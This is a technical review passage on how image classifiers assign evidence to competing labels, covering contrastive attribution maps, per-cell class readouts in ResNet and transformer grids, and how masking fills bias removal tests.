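At δ = 0.2, the "cello" score has to fall to 20% of its original value. Deleting the region from the two-stage map raises the "violin" score but doesn't lower the "cello" score that far. Deleting the much larger region from the separate map does, but it may also remove the evidence for "violin", and the two measures don't show what happened to that label. So neither region is known to pass. A region of intermediate size might pass, and a search that adds segments one at a time could find it.

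The other half of the test is also unresolved. For it to pass, deleting the strings would have to lower "violin" from 0.021 to 0.0042 or less and leave "cello" at 0.671 or more. The "violin" score is already so low that it is easy to push below its limit, so the cello photograph would be a weak test even if both halves passed. The screwdriver photograph would be better because both of its labels score high and their contrastive maps mark the handle and the shaft of a single tool.

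Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, come closest to measuring the effect on many images. They mask the pixels that a map ranks highest and compute the relative confidence drop,

$$\mathrm{RD} = (p_c - p_c^{*}) - (p_d - p_d^{*}),$$

where $c$ is the target label, $d$ is the most similar label and the asterisk marks a score after masking. A large value means that the mask hurt the target much more than its rival. Since they used collections in which all classes are birds, or all are cars, the two labels are normally rivals for one object.

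With Grad-CAM maps changed to contrast similar labels, masking 5% of the pixels gave averages of 0.192 on a collection of 525 bird species, 0.112 on another collection of 200 bird species and 0.060 on cars. Masking 10% raised the averages to 0.260, 0.121 and 0.071. Parts of one bird can therefore favour one species name over another, at least on average.

These values are well below what the removal test requires for a confident classifier. If the target starts at 0.9 and its rival at 0.05, the target must lose at least 0.72 and the rival may lose at most 0.01, so the relative drop must be at least 0.71. Averages of 0.06 to 0.26 suggest that such small masks seldom reach that threshold. But a minority of photographs could still pass, larger masks might do more, and the measure covers only one of the two regions the test needs. The search also found no separate regions for two breeds in the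 ridgeback photograph, which is consistent with passes being rare, though it is a single case.

In doubtful cases where two labels pass as δ-disjoint, it could help to enlarge each region to the whole object that contains it and redact again, though nobody seems to have tried this. Blanking the entire cello should make the classifier drop both "cello" and "violin", because both labels depend on that instrument. Blanking an entire mouse should not remove "computer keyboard", unless the classifier uses the mouse as evidence for the keyboard. The Segment Anything Model already produces masks for whole objects as well as parts, so the second redaction would take little extra work.

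### An earlier method that names a region and two labels

When Mummani and colleagues published their test in 2024, they knew of no earlier technique for answering this question. They cite neither Xie and colleagues, who had divided top labels by object in 2023, nor *Deliberative Explanations* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2019), which introduced a method for finding regions where two labels compete. That paper defines an insecurity as a triplet $(r, a, b)$, where $r$ is a region and $a$ and $b$ are two labels that the network might assign to it.

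To find these regions, they compute an attribution map for each label and one for a difficulty score, which estimates how hard the image is to classify. At each location they multiply three values,

$$m^{(a,b)} = m^{a} \times m^{b} \times m^{s},$$

where $m^s$ is the attribution for difficulty. The product is large only where both labels have evidence and the image is hard to classify. A threshold then turns the map into a region. Multiplication keeps the shared evidence that subtraction cancels. If both labels have the map (5, 0), the product is (25, 0), which correctly marks the first cell as shared.

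For a photograph of a glaucous gull, the method marked the legs and belly as a region where "California gull" and "herring gull" compete. Both species have the same leg colour and white belly as the glaucous gull. The network chose neither label, so the method can reveal competition that we would miss by looking only at the top label.

Wang and Vasconcelos tested the regions on the 100 hardest photographs from each of two collections, one of 200 bird species and one of scenes. For the birds, they counted a region as correct if it covered a body part that annotators had described in similar terms for both species. All versions of the method did much better than random selection, which had a precision of about 20%. A difficulty score from a second network, trained to predict difficulty, worked better than scores computed from the classifier's own output. On the scenes, leaving out the difficulty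 score lowered the average overlap with the correct regions from 23.8% to 23.3%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

They also showed people a marked region and example photographs from five classes, and asked which two classes the region could belong to. People picked the method's pair for 51.9% of its regions and for 26.3% of random crops of the same size. Guessing among the ten possible pairs would give 10%. The regions therefore look ambiguous to people, but neither test removed a region to see whether the network's scores depended on it.

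The method can also miss evidence that two labels share, because it attributes softmax scores rather than logits. When the two labels hold almost the whole score, their shared evidence nearly vanishes from the score maps, so the product could be small in the region that both labels depend on. This should matter less on the hard images that Wang and Vasconcelos chose, where other labels are likely to keep more of the score.

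*A Generalized Explanation Framework for Visualization of Deep Learning Model Predictions* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2023) later extended the product to three or more labels. Five candidate labels give ten sets of three, each with its own map, and the average value inside a region is used to rank the results. The framework also includes a map for the opposite purpose, finding what supports one label and not another. This map is the product of the chosen label's map, an inverted map of the rival label, and a map of the classifier's confidence.

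The claim of Mummani and colleagues is therefore defensible only if read narrowly. Wang and Vasconcelos had already described regions that two named labels share, and Xie and colleagues had sorted top labels by the object they refer to. Neither method gives a yes-or-no answer for a chosen pair of labels on one image, with regions that a reader can redact to check the answer. The product map will also find a shared region for "mouse" and "computer keyboard" if each label's map covers both objects and the image is hard enough. The pair of definitions and the certificates were new in 2024.

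### Contrastive attribution in 2025 and 2026

More recent researchers mostly study why a classifier prefers one label to another, and they describe more precisely what the two labels have in common. Zhang and colleagues trace the similarity between the labels' separate maps to the classifier's last layer. When Grad-CAM is applied to the final feature grids, its weight for each grid is proportional to the last layer's weight for that feature and label. Similar labels have similar weights, so their maps nearly coincide. For example, the blue grosbeak and the grandala are both blue birds that differ mainly in wing colour, and their separate maps cover the same blue body.

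Their solution is to compute the map for $z_c - \gamma z_d$, where $d$ is a similar label, instead of for the logit $z_c$ alone. At $\gamma = 0$ this is ordinary Grad-CAM, and larger values concentrate the map on differences such as the wings. They use $\gamma = 0.6$ by default and average over the three most similar labels.

Subtracting the logits before computing the map can give a different result from subtracting two finished maps, because Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. If a patch contributes −1 to the first label and −4 to the second, both finished maps show 0 for that patch, and so does their difference. Subtracting the logits first, with $\gamma = 1$, gives −1 − (−4) = 3, which correctly shows that the patch favours the first label.

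*Contrastive Concept Importance*, by Visser, Roberts and Hammer, divides the evidence by visual concept instead of by pixel. A program extracts ten recurring patterns from the activations of a ResNet-50 for each class, and integrated gradients then divides the gap between two logits among them. For each concept $i$, the result is a sum,

$$\mathrm{CCI}_i = P_i + Q_i,$$

where $P_i$ is how much the concept raises the first label's logit and $Q_i$ is how much it lowers the second's. Suppose a concept raises both logits, the first by 3 and the second by 2.5. Then $P_i = 3$, $Q_i = -2.5$ and their sum is only 0.5. The sum alone would make the concept look unimportant, but the two terms show that it is strong evidence for both labels.

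The network often confuses "beagle" with "English foxhound", and several important concepts raise both logits, apparently because they capture what hounds or dogs have in common. For "beagle" and "Rhodesian ridgeback", which it confuses less often, more of the concepts raise the "beagle" logit and barely affect the other. One would expect this difference if "beagle" shares most of its evidence with "English foxhound" and less with "Rhodesian ridgeback". Visser and colleagues also removed the highest-ranked concepts for 202 pairs of classes, and the gap between the logits changed more than when they removed random concepts.

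However, a shared concept doesn't prove a shared region, because two objects with the same texture could activate the same concept. One object can also activate many concepts. Visser and colleagues warn against relying on the exact size of the values, because the concepts only approximate the network's activations. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) tested concept-based contrastive explanations on rotated and noisy images and found that their robustness varied.

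Setpal and Liu stay with pixels and show that contrastive maps can contain everything the scores depend on. The cells of each map add up to the gap between the chosen label's logit and one rival's, and these gaps determine the score:

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne k} e^{-(z_k - z_j)}}.$$

A complete set of maps comparing "cello" with every other label would be enough to calculate its score of 0.839. The maps would still not show whether "cello" and "violin" compete for the same instrument, because the gaps between the two labels leave out the evidence they share.

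## Garden spider and spider web: reading class scores at each location

Many classifiers compute class scores at each location that keep this shared evidence, and you can read them without gradients or masks. Karjauv, who studied these scores in June 2026, calls the full set for an image its dense readout.

### The image logit as an average

ResNet-50 turns a 224 × 224 pixel photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of cells. Each cell holds 2,048 numbers that describe what the network has detected around that location. The network averages each number over the 49 cells, and its last layer computes one logit per label from the 2,048 averages.

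Let $h_i$ be the list of numbers at cell $i$ and $N$ the number of cells. For label $a$, the last layer uses a list of weights $w_a$ and a constant $b_a$. Then

$$z_a = w_a \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i\Big) + b_a$$
$$\phantom{z_a} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(w_a \cdot h_i + b_a\big).$$

The second line holds because a weighted sum of averages equals the average of the weighted sums. The expression in the last brackets, the local logit $z_a(i)$, is the logit that the last layer would compute from cell $i$ alone. The image's logit for a label is exactly the mean of that label's local logits across all cells. Applying the last layer to each cell before averaging gives the local logits for every label at every cell in a single run.

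This identity is older than Karjauv's paper. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues used it in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) to draw a map for one chosen label, and *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) includes a short proof. In *Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021), Yun, Oh and colleagues read out all 1,000 labels on a 15 × 15 grid and used the results to train other networks. One of their example photographs is labeled only "ox" but also shows a barn and a fence. A ResNet-50 reached 77.5% accuracy with the original labels, 78.4% with only the top local label for each crop, 78.5% with the local labels averaged over the whole image, and 78.9% with the full local labels. Having several labels and knowing their locations therefore helped about equally, and either alone gave most of the gain.

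The identity requires a linear layer directly after an average. ResNet-50, GoogleNet and Inception-v3 have this structure, but VGG-16 passes its grid through three fully connected layers, so it has no exact dense readout for the baseball and ridgeback photographs. Zhou and colleagues replaced such layers with an average and a single linear layer, then retrained the network. For their VGG network, the top-1 error rose only from 31.2% to 33.4%. But the retrained network is a new classifier and may use different evidence from the original.

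In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) show that Grad-CAM can highlight areas that a network with dense layers doesn't use. They trained a VGG-like network that could not use a strip at the bottom of the image, 54 pixels high and 24% of the image's area. Grad-CAM still highlighted parts of the strip. It gives each visual feature one weight for the whole grid, whereas a dense layer has separate weights for each location and can ignore some locations. If a network averages the grid cells before the dense layer, each feature does have the same weight everywhere.

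### Two labels on four cells

An invented example with four cells and two labels shows what averaging hides.

| | Local logits, label 1 | Local logits, label 2 | Image logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different locations | (8, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 8, 0, 0) | 2 and 2 |
| Same location | (8, 0, 0, 0) | (8, 0, 0, 0) | 2 and 2 |

The image logits are the same in both rows, so only the grid shows whether the labels share a location. If we remove the first cell's contribution by setting its local logits to zero, label 1 falls to 0 in both rows, but label 2 stays at 2 in the first row and falls to 0 in the second.

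This is an exception to the case against separate maps. In the earlier toy examples, regions could replace one another, so a region's importance depended on what else was visible. Cells can't replace one another, because each adds its own share to the logit whatever the others contain. One map per label is therefore enough to predict how removing any set of cells from the average would change the logits. But the removal test blanks pixels in the photograph, and blanking the pixels under one cell can change the local logits in many others.

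The comparison also needs both labels' logits in each cell, not just the highest-ranked label. Suppose label 1 has local logits (8, 7, 0, 0) and label 2 has (7, 8, 0, 0). A map of the top-ranked label in each cell would assign the first cell to label 1 and the second to label 2, although both labels have strong evidence in both cells. Two breed labels for one dog could therefore look like labels for two separate objects.

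### The spider on its web

Karjauv applied the dense readout to a photograph of a garden spider on its web, using ResNet-50. In the unmodified photograph, the top label is "spider web" in cells on the web and "garden spider" in cells on the animal. The classifier labels the whole image "garden spider".

We would expect this pattern if the labels rest on different parts of the image. It is weaker evidence than a certificate, because Karjauv reports only the highest-scoring label in each cell, and "garden spider" could score almost as high on the web. Some web cells switched to "garden spider" when Karjauv masked the animal, though the mask itself may have caused this.

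The photograph of the spider and the bee would be useful for comparison because Mummani and colleagues have already tested it for separate and shared regions. They used Inception-v3, so running the classifier once would give the local logits for "garden spider", "barn spider" and "bee". Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

### How often the grid contains the right label

Karjauv tested five trained classifiers on ImageNet's validation images, for which annotators had drawn boxes around the labeled objects. EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, Swin is a transformer, and MaxViT combines the two designs. All five have a 7 × 7 grid. A cell counts as foreground if any part of it overlaps a box.

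| Network | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy | True label wins in at least one foreground cell | Foreground cells won by the true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 78.4% | 94.3% | 93.7% | 44.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 95.1% | 94.3% | 33.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 83.7% | 96.7% | 94.7% | 58.3% |
| Swin | 83.1% | 96.4% | 94.2% | 75.2% |
| MaxViT | 84.7% | 96.9% | 94.8% | 77.3% |

For every network, the true label scores highest somewhere on the object in over 90% of images. This measure is lenient because one correct cell is enough, and an ordinary top-5 list contains the true label slightly more often. The last column gives a stricter measure. In ResNet-50, another label has the top score in about two thirds of the foreground cells, partly because a box also contains some background. The top label at a single cell on the object would therefore often be wrong.

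Karjauv also used a set of revised labels that allows several correct answers per image. The labels that win anywhere on the grid include 89.7% to 92.0% of these valid labels, which is 1.2 to 7.1 percentage points above the rate at which the network's single top label is valid. The comparison favours the grid, because the grid can produce up to 49 labels while the image-level answer is a single label. The result shows that valid labels are present before averaging, but not how many wrong labels appear beside them.

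ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that standard classifiers usually get wrong, gives clearer evidence that averaging scores across locations hides correct labels. The dataset has no bounding boxes, so Karjauv counted an image as a success if the correct label scored highest in at least one cell.

| Network | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy | True label wins in at least one cell |
|---|---|---|---|
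| EfficientNet | 3.8% | 16.6% | 30.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 7.2% | 24.8% | 38.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 17.9% | 43.9% | 51.9% |
| Swin | 18.0% | 42.9% | 51.1% |
| MaxViT | 23.3% | 49.2% | 56.9% |

Here the true label appears more often in the grid than in the top-5 list. Averaging can dilute the evidence for a small object, because a local logit of 8 in one of 49 cells adds only 0.16 to the image's logit. A label may therefore have strong evidence in one place but score too low to be included in a search that tests only the top five labels.

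### Scenes with several objects

The experiments on COCO come closer to the problem of two correct labels, because almost 60% of the validation images contain objects from more than one of the 80 categories. Karjauv took ten networks that others had trained without these category labels and trained only a linear layer on top of each. Each training image had one label, chosen at random from the categories present.

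The tested label won in at least one cell on its object in 50.7% to 93.5% of images, and DINOv2, a transformer, had the highest rate. The label also won in at least one cell outside the object in 75.7% to 93.2% of images, so the cells where it won were a poor guide to where the object ended. Karjauv also scaled each list of features to a fixed length before the linear layer. If each cell's list is scaled separately, the local logits no longer average exactly to the image's logits.

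The generated scenes, which contain three to five geometric symbols, provide a cleaner test because every symbol's position is known. Both networks reached only about 26% accuracy on these images. When Karjauv read the same networks cell by cell, the highest-scoring label matched a symbol in that cell for 94% of foreground cells in ResNet-18 and 63% in ViT-S/32, a small transformer. The training penalty applied only to the image-level output, so neither network received the symbols' locations.

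This is the strongest result for reading two labels separately. The image-level scores are ambiguous by design, but ResNet-18 nearly always places the labels on the right symbols. The transformer's lower figure may reflect its training, since its cell accuracy fell from 63% after 32 passes through the data to 35.5% after 74. Karjauv warns against treating the difference between the two models as a ranking of their designs.

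The experiment covers only images where both labels are present. A second test could use images of a single symbol and train the network with either of two names for it, chosen at random. The local logits for both names should then be high in the same cells. Without such images, we know that the readout can separate labels that belong to different parts of the image, but not whether it assigns labels that compete for one object to the same part.

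### Coarse cells and no label for background

On a 7 × 7 grid, neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart in a 224-pixel image. A small ball in a player's hand may fall in the same cell as the hand, so "baseball" and "ballplayer" could share a cell simply because the grid is coarse.

ImageNet classifiers also have no label for "nothing here", so every cell gets a top label, even one that contains only sky. Karjauv tried to discard doubtful cells by setting a minimum score. For ConvNeXt, one rule reduced the share of images with the true label in a background cell from 55.2% to 45.4%, but it also reduced the share of correct foreground cells from 58.3% to 54.1%. Some background cells get their top label with high confidence, so no threshold removes them all.

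Other background wins occur because the network has learned what typically surrounds an object. With the labeled object masked, "basketball" still won in at least one background cell in 98% of its images for MaxViT and 96% for Swin. Karjauv looked at the images and found that these cells often lay on players or the court. If "basketball" and a label for the player shared those cells, that would not show that both labels named the same object.

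### What each cell can see

The main difficulty is that a cell's position on the grid doesn't tell us which pixels determined its contents. The region of the image that can affect a cell is its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculate it by working backwards through the layers. If $r_l$ is its width at layer $l$, then one layer earlier the width is

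$$r_{l-1} = s_l\, r_l + (k_l - s_l),$$

where $k_l$ is the width of the layer's filter and $s_l$ is the number of positions the filter moves at each step. Two layers with filters of width 3 that move one position at a time give widths of 1, 3 and 5. If the earlier layer moves two positions at a time, the last width is 7.

For ResNet-50, the receptive field is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the image. With the padding that Araujo and colleagues list, even the top-left cell can receive information from every pixel of a 224 × 224 image. For Inception-v3, the receptive field is 1,311 pixels wide. Pixels near the centre of a receptive field have many more routes to the cell and usually carry more weight, so a cell's position still suggests which part of the image influences it most, though pixels elsewhere can influence it too.

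Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, using networks that compare each cell with learned examples of object parts. They marked the area where a part matched best, then changed only pixels outside it, choosing the changes that would weaken the match most. In one example, match strength fell by 75%. Such deliberate changes exaggerate what happens in ordinary photographs, but they show that a marked area need not contain all the pixels that affect its value.

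A network can avoid the problem if each cell receives input from only a small patch of the image. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, changed ResNet-50 so that each cell receives at most 33 × 33 pixels. The resulting network, BagNet-33, still averages its local logits and reaches 87.6% top-5 accuracy. If two parts of the image are more than 33 pixels apart, changing both shifts its logits by the sum of the shifts from changing each alone. For this network, separate maps can nearly replace the removal test, because blanking pixels can change local logits only in cells whose patches overlap those pixels.

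The map can correctly identify the patch that supports a label, but someone has to look at the patch to see whether it shows the labelled object. BagNet-33 mistook a cleaver for "granny smith", an apple, because pieces of green cucumber in the photograph had apple-like edges. It also learned to recognise a tench, a large fish, partly from the fingers of the person holding it up.

### Object evidence in background cells

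Transformers further weaken the link between cells and pixels. They divide the image into patches, and self-attention passes information between them in every layer. By the last layer, the representation of a patch of grass may carry information about the animal standing on it.

Karjauv measured how often the true label won in at least one background cell, first on the original images and then with the object masked.

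| Network | Original image | Object masked |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 55.3% | 24.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 55.2% | 34.7% |
| Swin | 89.2% | 35.8% |
| MaxViT | 90.3% | 37.9% |

For Swin and MaxViT, the rate falls by more than 50 points, so many of the background wins depended on the object being visible. Karjauv contrasts this with the smaller drops in convolutional networks, but one of these, EfficientNet, loses more than half of its background wins, almost the same proportion as the two networks with self-attention. Masking also introduces an unnatural patch, which may account for some of the drop.

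Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, found a stronger mismatch in ViT-B/16, a standard transformer. They measured how closely each patch resembled the network's summary of the whole image. The closest patch lay inside the object's bounding box in 42.7% of images, compared with 68.4% for a ResNet. Masking the half of the input patches most similar to the summary barely affected accuracy, while masking patches with low similarity reduced it sharply. The patches that best matched the summary were therefore mostly not the ones whose pixels accuracy depended on. These figures don't transfer directly to the dense readout, which measures local logits rather than similarity to a summary.

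Shi and colleagues also limited how far information could spread by restricting every layer of a smaller transformer to attention within small windows. The share of images with the closest patch inside the box rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. The spread of information thus seems to help the network classify images, which makes it hard to remove without losing accuracy.

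Many transformers classify from a separate summary token instead of averaging their patches. The identity then fails, but one can still apply the last layer to each patch. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports that using a single patch from the final layer classified 75.75% of validation images correctly, averaged over all patch positions. Many of those patches must have come from outside the object.

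Training with an average may make patches less local. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) compares the two kinds of transformer and finds that the final patches correspond less clearly to their own part of the image when the network averages them. In the last layers of such a network, a single patch was about as useful for classification as all the patches together. This is a problem for the dense readout because its arithmetic is exact only for networks that use an average.

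The last layer also affects the class scores at each location. Karjauv replaced the linear layer of a ResNet-18 with a three-layer classifier and retrained the network. Image-level accuracy rose from 70.5% to 71.4%, but the share of foreground cells where the correct class scored highest fell from 52.8% to 16.3%. The new classifier may rely on combinations of features that appear only after averaging, such as a wheel in one cell and a windscreen in another.

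### Comparing two labels on one grid

Karjauv suggests that local scores could help distinguish competition between objects from competition over shared features such as fur or texture, but the paper doesn't score any pair of labels as resting on the same or different evidence. Doing so would require images where the right answer is known and a rule for comparing two sets of local logits.

The keyboard and mouse example shows why the rule is hard to choose. For a network that averages its final grid and then applies a linear layer, Grad-CAM on that grid is the positive part of the local logits, apart from the constant $b_a$ and a change of scale. The nearly identical maps that Xie and colleagues obtained from ResNet-50 therefore imply that "computer keyboard" and "mouse" have their strongest local logits in much the same cells. The dense readout would still show this overlap. It would let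 us compare the two labels within each cell, but that comparison also separates parts of a single object, as it did for the screwdriver's handle and shaft.

One possible rule avoids part of the trade-off between separate and subtracted maps. For labels $a$ and $b$, compute at each cell how far $a$ leads all labels outside the pair:

$$\lambda_a(i) = z_a(i) - \ln \sum_{j \ne a,b} e^{z_j(i)},$$

and do the same for $b$. Any pattern common to the maps of all labels cancels, while evidence that only $a$ and $b$ share remains. In the earlier two-cell example, an arbitrary pattern had changed the maps (4, 0) and (0, 4) into (14, 0) and (10, 4). If the only other label has the map (10, 0), the leads are (4, 0) and (0, 4) again. If both labels instead had the map (5, 0) and the other label had (0, 0), both leads would be (5, 0), so the shared evidence would survive. The leads no longer average to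 the image-level lead, because the logarithm isn't linear, and nobody appears to have tested them on photographs.

Even a reliable rule for cells would not settle what counts as an object. Zhou and colleagues show a photograph whose top five labels include "dome" and "palace", which both describe the same building. The map for "dome" marks the building's round upper part, and the map for "palace" marks its flat lower part.

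## Masking the spider: how far removal tests can be trusted

Redacting part of an image adds a patch of uniform colour with a sharp outline, and the classifier may respond to that patch. Karjauv found signs of this in the photograph of a garden spider on its web, using ResNet-50 and reading the top label in each cell of the network's final grid.

### Four versions of one photograph

When Karjauv covered the spider with a solid mask, several web cells next to the mask switched from "spider web" to "garden spider", although the spider was no longer visible.

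The network might have learned to predict "garden spider" from such a web alone. To check this, Karjauv used Nano Banana 2, a Google image generator, to replace the spider with more web. The web cells kept the label "spider web", so the web alone was not enough to produce "garden spider". Karjauv then put the same mask on the spider-free picture, and some web cells switched to "garden spider" again. Changing the mask's colour made no difference.

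The most informative comparison is between the spider-free picture with and without the mask, because only the patch differs. Comparing the two masked pictures is less informative. If the generator changed only pixels under the mask, those pictures are identical and must give the same result.

Karjauv concludes that the switch seems tied to the mask, but leaves the cause open. Cells near the mask receive information from its unnatural border, but this doesn't explain why they switch to the label of the hidden animal. The patch may interact with nearby features, the last layer may entangle the two labels, or the mask may disrupt the network's normalisation layers. The test used only one photograph, and Karjauv doesn't report placing the mask elsewhere on the web, so we don't know whether any patch would have the same effect.

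Figures for the whole class suggest the photograph is not unusual. With the object masked, the share of "garden spider" images in which that label won at least one background cell rose from 33.3% to 66.7%. Most classes don't behave this way, since the average for ResNet-50 fell. But the share also rose from 33.3% to 71.8% for "jacamar", a tropical bird, and from 0% to 20% for "soup bowl". Karjauv suggests that typical surroundings, such as foliage or tableware, may support these labels more strongly once the object is hidden. The inpainting test counts against this explanation for one spider, but nobody seems to have repeated it for the other classes.

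### How a patch can produce a wrong verdict

If the patch caused the change in scores, a certificate still meets the definition but no longer shows which part of the image the label depends on.

The spider photograph shows how this could lead to a false "same region" verdict. ResNet-50 still labelled the photograph "garden spider" after the animal was masked, although masking it is the natural way to separate that label from "spider web". Karjauv doesn't report the scores, so the label may have lost most of its score and still ranked first. If it kept more than a fifth of its score, masking the spider would fail as a redaction. The search might then find no separate regions, and a larger redaction that suppresses both labels would make the pair δ-overlapping. This can also happen if patches lower every high score, because no redaction can then suppress one label and preserve the other.

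A false "different regions" verdict can arise only if the patches favour one label over the other. When two dog breeds share nearly all of the score, a redaction only has to shift the gap between their logits. A patch on the dog's back might favour one breed through its colour or outline, and a patch on the legs might favour the other. The search makes such errors more likely because it tries many redactions and stops at the first one that passes.

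### What "redaction to zero" means

Mummani and colleagues redact pixels by setting them to zero after preprocessing. For VGG-16, this fills the redacted area with the dataset's average colour, a brownish grey, although their figures show it as black. Some versions of Inception-v3 scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, so zero is a mid-grey.

Checking a VGG-16 certificate by painting the region black before preprocessing gives the network strongly negative values instead of zeros, which is a different test and may have a different result. A certificate should state the fill value and whether it applies before or after preprocessing. Mummani and colleagues claim only that zero works well in practice, not that it is the only proper choice.

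### Missingness bias

Experiments suggest that average colour is not a neutral replacement for removed pixels. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, use the term "missingness bias" for errors caused by how a test represents missing pixels. They removed 16 × 16 patches from 10,000 ImageNet validation images and compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a transformer of similar size.

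For ResNet-50, Jain and colleagues painted the missing patches black. Removal was cleaner with the transformer, which turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so the researchers could delete the tokens for the missing patches without replacing them.

When half of each image was removed at random, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated labels, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", while the transformer's stayed spread across the classes. ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly when the least prominent patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of its new labels had little to do with the original ones.

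Jain and colleagues found similar results for Inception-v3 and a variant of VGG-16, so the bias affects the kinds of network used in the removal test. It also appeared when they removed irregular segments instead of squares. Filling the patches with the dataset's average colour, a random colour or random noise worked about as badly as black. Blurring reduced the bias but left some of the evidence in place, since people could still roughly recognise completely blurred images. Very large patches caused less bias than small ones.

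A certificate may cover much less than half the image, so the bias could be weaker there. The bias also depends on the type of network. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for the transformer, as they had for ResNet-50, it showed more bias than when they deleted tokens, but still less than ResNet-50.

They also ran a test closer to the two-label problem. They trained both networks to name all the objects in COCO photographs, then removed the people from 21,634 images but kept any areas marked as other objects. The ResNet was more likely than the transformer to change its answers about the remaining objects. Blanking a player could likewise lower the score for "baseball" even with the ball in view. Some of these changes may be legitimate, though, because a network can use a person as evidence for a nearby object.

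Deleting tokens avoids the need to choose a fill, but it works only for transformers, so its results don't apply to VGG-16. It also removes a whole patch even when the region covers only part of it.

### Retraining and correction

When masking part of an image lowers a classifier's accuracy, the drop can come from both the lost information and the image's strange appearance. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet image with the average colour, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels clearly held much of the necessary information, but the original network couldn't use it in such unfamiliar images. Scattering the fill over 90% of the pixels is much harsher than blanking a few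 segments, so a certificate would probably be less affected.

Retraining can't make an existing certificate trustworthy, because the retrained network is a different classifier, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues. Even without retraining, removing a segment cut along an object's outline may leave a similar clue, since a blanked ball leaves a round patch. For classifiers still being trained, *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) describes deleting patches from half of the training images, so that the network learns from both whole and masked images.

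A newer method leaves the classifier unchanged and corrects its logits. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, replace the list of logits $z$ with

$$z' = Wz + b,$$

where $W$ is a table of weights and $b$ a list of constants. They choose both so that the corrected logits for a masked image favour the label that the classifier gave to the complete image. On brain scans, chest X-rays and images of breast tissue, they masked up to 15/16 of each image for a transformer called ViT-B/16. They report that the correction is often as good as retraining or better at reducing the bias.

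For ImageNet's 1,000 labels, $W$ and $b$ would contain 1,001,000 numbers, so the correction could fit the examples too closely. Sridhar and colleagues suggest a simpler version that rescales each logit separately and would need only 2,000. The correction is also fitted to produce the original label even when the mask hides all the evidence for it, so in a removal test it could keep that label's score high when it should fall.

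### Filling the gap with a realistic image

Inpainting avoids the flat patch by using a generative model to fill the gap with plausible content. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) used inpainting with the image generator Stable Diffusion to compare attribution methods. Its ranking differed considerably from those obtained with conventional fills, especially for convolutional networks. *What Do They See?* (2026) chose inpainting over solid colours and blurring for a study of driving scenes, to keep the altered images close to the driving model's training data.

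An inpainted image needs checking too. Jeon (2025) warns in *ControlFill* that the generator may put another object into the gap. *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal* (2025) identifies two common faults, hallucinated content and a bias towards the shape of the mask. For instance, removing a ball leaves a round hole, which the generator might fill with an orange.

Repeating a removal test with a second generator helps show whether the result depends on the first. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) made 1,306 object removals with Nano Banana 2 and repeated them with a different type of model. Its main finding, that vision-language models and people differ in which objects matter most to a scene's description, held with both generators.

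*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) is more pessimistic and rejects removal tests as a measure of attribution quality in its setting. It tested medical images with three fills: the image's average value, the midpoint between its darkest and brightest values, and an average of healthy training images. The results depended on the fill, and there was no clear way to decide which one to trust. For a certificate, a less drastic response is to require the same result from several fills.

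### Checking one certificate

We can check the "baseball" certificate by keeping the region $S_1$ fixed and changing only the fill. Searching for a new region with each fill would create more chances of finding one that passes by accident. *MambaLIFT* (2026) similarly keeps its attribution maps unchanged when it runs a pixel-replacement test first with average colour and then with blurring.

Solid-colour fills are not enough, because they all share the same sharp outline. Changing the colour made no difference for the spider, and several fills had similar biases in Jain and colleagues' experiments. A better set would include the average colour, random values drawn from the image's own colours, a strong blur and at least one inpainted version. *IBO* (2024) describes the random values as more realistic than black or blurring.

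The check also needs a control mask, a patch of the same size and shape placed outside both certificate regions. If the control suppresses "baseball" too, the original drop may have little to do with the ball. Trying several positions is best, because one control might cover real evidence, such as the field. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) uses a related test for networks that label every pixel, comparing the drops from masking important pixels inside and outside the target.

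The table shows the check for $S_1$ at δ = 0.2. Each entry gives the score for "baseball", then "ballplayer". The scores for $S_1$ with average colour are real, and the others are invented.

| Fill | $S_1$ filled | Control filled | Does $S_1$ pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0.098, 0.797 | 0.47, 0.50 | yes |
| Random image colours | 0.08, 0.74 | 0.45, 0.48 | yes |
| Strong blur | 0.10, 0.82 | 0.50, 0.48 | yes |
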